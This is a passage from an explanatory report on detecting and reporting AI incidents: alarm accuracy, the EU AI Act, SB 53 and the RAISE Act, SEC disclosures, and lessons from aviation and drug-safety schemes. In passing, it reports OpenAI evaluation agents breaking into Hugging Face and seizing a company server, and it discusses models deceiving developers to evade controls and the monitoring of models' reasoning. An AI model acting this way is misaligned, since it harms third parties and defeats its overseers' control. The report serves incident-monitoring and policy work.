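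HealthMap, which started in 2006, automatically searches news and other online sources. Late on December 30, 2019, it issued an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and ProMED published a more detailed one within the hour. The World Health Organization picked up the news on December 31. Although HealthMap quickly found the outbreak that became the COVID-19 pandemic, its software rated the seriousness at only three out of five.

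Outbreak detection seems to have become faster. Emily Chan and colleagues examined outbreaks that the World Health Organization had confirmed between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the median time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. Online monitoring probably helped, and better laboratories and new international reporting rules may have helped too.

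From 2008, Google Flu Trends estimated the level of flu in the United States from Google searches instead of reports. Google's researchers had tested 50 million search terms against official figures and kept the 45 that worked best together. The estimates were available one or two weeks before the official figures, and their average correlation with those figures was 0.97 on data the researchers had held back for testing.

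Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came in the spring, outside the usual season. A 2014 analysis by David Lazer and colleagues found that it later overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple projection from three-week-old official data was more accurate. Some of the search terms it used probably tracked winter rather than flu, and Google kept changing its search engine in ways that altered what people typed. News about a bad flu season may also have led healthy people to search for symptoms.

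Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's estimates with the delayed official data worked better than using either alone. A monitor of AI incidents based on user posts could make the same errors as Google's estimates, but AI monitors can rarely be corrected this way because few kinds of AI harm have an official count.

### Wars are easier to predict where there is already fighting

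ProMED and HealthMap look for outbreaks that have already begun, but conflict researchers have attempted the harder task of forecasting wars. Thomas Chadefaux (2014) built a weekly index of tension from a century of newspaper articles and compared it with the wars that followed. The number of news items about conflict rose sharply before wars began. Using only information available at the time, the method could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence.

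That result is encouraging, but Chadefaux had more than 200 wars since 1900 to learn from. Wars also tend to follow public quarrels, because governments make threats and move troops before they attack. OpenAI's agents made no announcements before their attack, which the company describes as the first known case of its kind.

Predicting the first outbreak of violence in a peaceful country is especially difficult, and ordinary accuracy figures can hide this. Imagine a world with 20 countries at war and 80 at peace. A year later, two of the countries at war are at peace, and one of the peaceful countries has gone to war. A forecaster who predicted no change would be right about 97 of the 100 countries but would miss the only new war.

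A country's recent history of violence is a very good guide to whether it will have more, but it is of little help for countries that have been peaceful for many years. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting conflict in these countries the "hard problem". To address it, they used software to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, and fed changes in the topics into a forecasting model. News text added useful information for these countries, although the forecasts remained much less accurate than for countries with recent fighting.

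ViEWS, a forecasting project based at Uppsala University, publishes monthly predictions of political violence up to three years ahead. Its organisers also ran a competition to predict *changes* in the number of deaths, because forecasters can predict the number itself well just by assuming that today's wars will continue.

AI harms that already happen every week, such as deepfake scams, are like a war already under way, and a monitor can safely predict more of them next month. The first AI-assisted attack that shuts down a hospital network would be a hard case in Mueller and Rauh's sense, because there are no earlier examples to show what the news looks like just before one.

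### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a good alarm is usually wrong if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose that 1% of weeks come just before a serious event, which means about one such event every two years. An alarm sounds in 80% of those weeks, but also in 5% of all other weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
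| Weeks before a serious event | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other weeks | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All weeks | 57.5 | 942.5 | 1,000 |

**share of alarms that are right = 8 / (8 + 49.5) = 14%**

The alarm would sound about three times a year, and about six of every seven alarms would be false. It would still be informative, because the chance of a serious event is 1% in an average week, 14% in a week when the alarm sounds, and 0.2% in a week when it does not.

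| Version of the alarm | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| As above | 14% |
| Catches every event instead of 80% | 17% |
| Sounds in 1% of other weeks instead of 5% | 45% |
| Catches only half of events, but sounds in 1% of other weeks | 34% |
| As above, but serious events are ten times rarer | 1.6% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few events. A monitor that waited for a second, independent source before issuing an alert would miss some events but might still be much more useful.

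Nobody knows these rates for AI. Running a monitor for a year or two would show its false-alarm rate. Measuring the share of serious events it catches would take far longer, because ten such events would take about 19 years to occur. Even if the monitor caught eight of those ten, the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

OpenAI states that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had used what it learned from the attack to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the system would be expected to catch it. OpenAI does not report how often the system would have raised false alarms in ordinary weeks.

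### What to do when the alarm sounds

An alarm that is right 14% of the time can be well worth having if the response is cheap. Acting on it makes sense when

**chance that the alarm is right × loss from the event × share of the loss that acting prevents > cost of acting**

If acting prevents half of the harm from an event, the expected benefit is 7% of that harm (14% × 50%), so acting is worthwhile when the event would do more than about 14 times as much harm as the response. Checking logs or pausing an experiment for a day easily meets that condition if the alternative is a break-in at another company, but switching off a service that millions of people use might not.

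Mueller and Rauh reach a similar conclusion about wars. Because wars are so destructive, acting on uncertain forecasts in their model saves more than a trillion dollars compared with waiting for violence to start, even if the interventions are fairly ineffective.

OpenAI's new rule for its own alerts follows the same reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff correctly traced an alert to the agents and their message board, but the evaluation continued.

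An accurate alarm can look false if people act on it and prevent the harm. If OpenAI had ended the evaluation on June 27, the Hugging Face attack would probably never have happened, and OpenAI's staff might have remembered the alert as an overreaction. A monitor should record what people did after each alarm, or it will count alarms that helped prevent disasters as false.

Acting on early reports is also riskier when the response involves a rival. A company that pauses its own experiment loses some time, but a government that publicly accuses another country can't easily take it back. An American company's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but between July 16 and July 20 nobody had publicly identified the attacker. China would have been a tempting guess, because Anthropic had blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for an AI-driven hacking campaign only eight months earlier. American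 sanctions based on that guess would have punished China for an attack it didn't carry out.

Such a mistake could even look correct afterward. China would have protested and perhaps threatened countermeasures, which would have raised a tension index based on hostile words and acts. An analyst who saw the index rise after the alarm might conclude that the alarm had been right, although the response to it had caused the increase.

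In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike before it became clear that the rocket was harmless. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

A private enquiry is often a better first response than a public accusation. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen login details it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. The two companies identified the likely source within a day. Governments could make similar private enquiries through the AI incident channel that the US and China agreed to set up in September, provided that whoever answers can quickly find out what their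 own country's companies have been running.

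## Would compulsory reporting and company disclosures fill the gaps?

A law can make a company report an incident that no journalist has noticed. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require companies to report some incidents. Each law covers only a small part of what the news databases record, and very little of what companies report will reach the public.

### Who must report what?

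| Duty | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same harms | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
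| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| | | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

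The deadline under Article 73 depends on the harm. AI CERTs lists two days for damage to critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten days for a death and 15 for other serious incidents.

Article 73 has had little to apply to so far. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 kept its starting date of August 2026, but providers can hardly report on high-risk systems before the rules defining them apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their makers substantially modify them. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

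Under the amended AI Act, incident reports on some high-risk systems go straight to the AI Office, mainly when one company built both the system and the model behind it. The office must publish its decisions when it finds that such a company broke the rules, but it doesn't have to publish the incident reports.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts incident reports from public records requests. Beginning in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with anonymised totals. There is no official count yet of reports from the law's first year. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so the office may have to omit most details from the summary to keep the companies anonymous.

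New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a report must contain the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. California requires the same four items. Neither state requires reports to include how much people used the model, so even a complete set would show the number of reported incidents but not the amount of use behind them.

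### Which known events would count?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final law also counts serious injuries.
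- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Few events in the news databases come close to this. The AI Act covers more events, as the next table shows for seven from earlier sections, assuming each had happened in the EU with the high-risk rules in force. The answers are interpretations of the law, and a regulator or court might disagree with some of them.

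| Event | Reportable under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Romance scam with cloned voices and more than 20,000 alleged victims | Probably not, because voice-cloning software is not normally high-risk |
| AI-generated errors in a law firm's bankruptcy motion | No |
| Self-driving bus hits a wall | No, because vehicles have separate rules |
| Hiring software secretly scores applicants | Yes, if it breached their fundamental rights |
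| Wrongful arrest after a facial recognition mistake | Probably |
| Suicide of a boy attached to a companion chatbot | Only if the chatbot ran on one of the most powerful models |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Unclear |

SB 53 would probably not require a report on any of the seven cases. The bus and the hiring software are not known to use frontier models. The scam allegedly took about $28 million, which is below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm, and a single suicide is far below the threshold for deaths.

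The Hugging Face attack is the most surprising omission, because SB 53 was mainly meant to address dangerous behaviour by the most advanced models. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10, 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena argue that the attack shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

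OpenAI at least partly agrees. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the breach of the Australian government website. But it might not cover the last internal warning before the attack, when agents took over one of OpenAI's own servers.

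### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the passages were generic, though, and a warning about a risk doesn't show that an incident occurred.

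In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies. They then searched for those incidents in each company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the following 12 months.

| Strongest disclosure within a year | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The filing identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
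| The filing mentions a related lawsuit or investigation, but does not describe the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or the same type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the other 194.

The seven incidents in the first two rows mostly involved large losses or official proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million in connection with its robotaxi company, Cruise. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 least serious ones, which is too few to tell whether severity affected disclosure.

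To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents in the last two rows and found no missed disclosures. Because they checked only 40, the search could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of the 300 incidents, or some 20. The true share could therefore be several times higher than they found and still be below 10%.

Chincholikar and Chawla do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three quarters of the matched incidents, and one bad chatbot reply hardly affects the value of a company that size. The study left out 243 incidents because they involved private companies, which do not file these reports.

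Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%), which agrees closely with the other study. They classify 845 incidents (44.5%) as "covered", but this only means that the company's filings mentioned the same *type* of risk, out of 24 types, both before and after the incident. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. This incident counts as covered because Alphabet's filings had already warned of that kind of harm, although they did not have to mention the student.

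Half of the incidents (950) involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. This share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026 because companies began to list more kinds of risk. This is some improvement, but a company can lower its share by adding a paragraph of warnings without acknowledging any incident.

Filings also cover some harms much better than others. They included the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. When changes to Google's search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, neither Alphabet's earlier filing nor its later one mentioned that kind of harm, which its investors had little reason to worry about.

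*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI risks to existing filings and points to a 2023 rule that gives companies four days to report a material cyberattack. A similar rule for AI incidents would reveal expensive failures sooner. It would do little for the Turkish news sites, because companies would still have to report only the incidents that cost investors money.

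### What companies volunteer

Companies can also respond publicly to an incident when no law requires it, but they rarely do. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found an official response to only 48 of the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. Even when a large technology company had both built and operated the system, many incidents received few formal responses or none, so knowing which company was responsible does not guarantee an explanation.

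In September 2026, OpenAI committed to reporting cases of misalignment in its models. The six it disclosed that month are useful as case studies, but OpenAI chooses what to publish, so a rise or fall in the number of reports would be weak evidence about the models.

Outside evaluators working inside a company can look for events that it has missed or would rather not mention. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

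Under these arrangements, evaluators don't have to wait for the company to decide that an event qualifies, an advantage that no reporting law provides. The arrangements' weakness is that the company agrees the scope beforehand. METR's agreement on the Hugging Face attack, for instance, left out OpenAI's own investigation. A delay could also matter a great deal if another company is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Illinois has gone beyond voluntary access and passed the first American law that requires third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

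### Aviation, medicines and cars

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 as a response to this problem. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme now receives around 100,000 reports a year, many of them about near misses that would otherwise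 have stayed secret.

People choose whether to report to NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme, and a pilot who thinks a controller has noticed a mistake has an extra reason to report it. NASA therefore warns against using the reports to estimate how often something happens. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people trust the scheme more.

Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors and patients can file reports, and drug companies must report serious side effects. The scheme can detect effects that are too rare to show up in a trial of a few thousand patients. But most side effects go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of such schemes in several countries in 2006, and in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Reports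 also increase when a medicine is new or in the news. So a drug with twice as many Yellow Card reports as another is not necessarily twice as dangerous, even if the same number of people take each.

American crash reporting for automated vehicles is the closest example of what a broad AI reporting law might look like. Companies have had to file crash reports since 2021, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes the data. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports for 2024 alone, far more than the 75 self-driving incidents that the AI Incident Database lists from more than ten years.

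Compulsory reports can still mislead. Tesla had 273 of the 392 crashes in the first batch of data on driver-assistance systems. But its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained, so the agency warned against comparing companies. Rule changes can also distort trends. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of self-driving crashes that caused only property damage below $1,000, so the 42% fall in crashes per mile between 2024 and 2025 may look slightly larger than it was.

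Companies may also leave the most serious details out of their reports. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the agency did not mention the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty, which the agency could impose only because the report was compulsory.

### Objections to wider duties

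Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, worries that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce little useful information. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports that he would prefer a narrow focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The concern is reasonable, especially for small firms, but SB 53 already has a narrow focus, and it missed the Hugging Face attack. A report with four short items also takes little work to write. Finding and investigating incidents takes more work, but a careful developer should be doing that anyway.

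A broad duty could also produce more trivial reports than regulators could handle. They could not read a form for each of the 4 million harmful conversations about suicide that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025. For frequent events like these, developers could instead report totals every few months, along with the number of relevant conversations, which would give regulators the measure of exposure that incident reports lack. Developers could then file individual reports only for deaths, break-ins and serious near misses.

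Secrecy is harder to deal with. An exact description of how an agent escaped could help somebody repeat the attack, and the agent's logs may contain users' private information. Yet investigators often need those logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain that if an agent sends confidential files to a stranger, the cause could be a web page with hidden malicious instructions, weak filtering by the developer, or the agent's misunderstanding of its task. A news story will seldom show which. The paper recommends putting some information in the incident report and having developers keep the rest, such as activity logs, for investigators who ask for it. This would let somebody outside the company examine the details without making them all public.

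Companies also fear that reports will be used against them in court, so a reporting duty could lead them to monitor their models less. The 15 days under SB 53 begin when the developer *discovers* an incident, and a company that monitors less will discover less and have less to report. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Australian breach. Aviation reduced the fear of blame by protecting people who report honest mistakes and by sending the reports to NASA instead of the regulator. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* similarly recommends compulsory reports to an independent outside body. Protection from penalties makes sense for near misses, but it would be hard to justify to the family of someone who had died. A duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI has proposed, would also make it harder for companies to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

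### What public databases would still add

Reporting laws apply to companies that build or operate AI systems, and people who run deepfake scams will not report themselves. The laws also miss small developers and companies in most of the world. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. Mengesha and colleagues write that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, none of which has to combine them.

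Publication can also change companies' behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that injuries at American mines fell after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings. It is uncertain whether AI companies would react the same way, but they have less reason to fear embarrassment over a report that only officials will read.

Public records also let outsiders check what companies tell the authorities. A regulator's confidential reports could in turn serve as the second list that capture-recapture needs, although companies may fail to report some incidents that never reach the press either. The regulator could publish the share of its reports that also appear in the AI Incident Database without naming any company, which would give the database's users a better idea of how much it misses.
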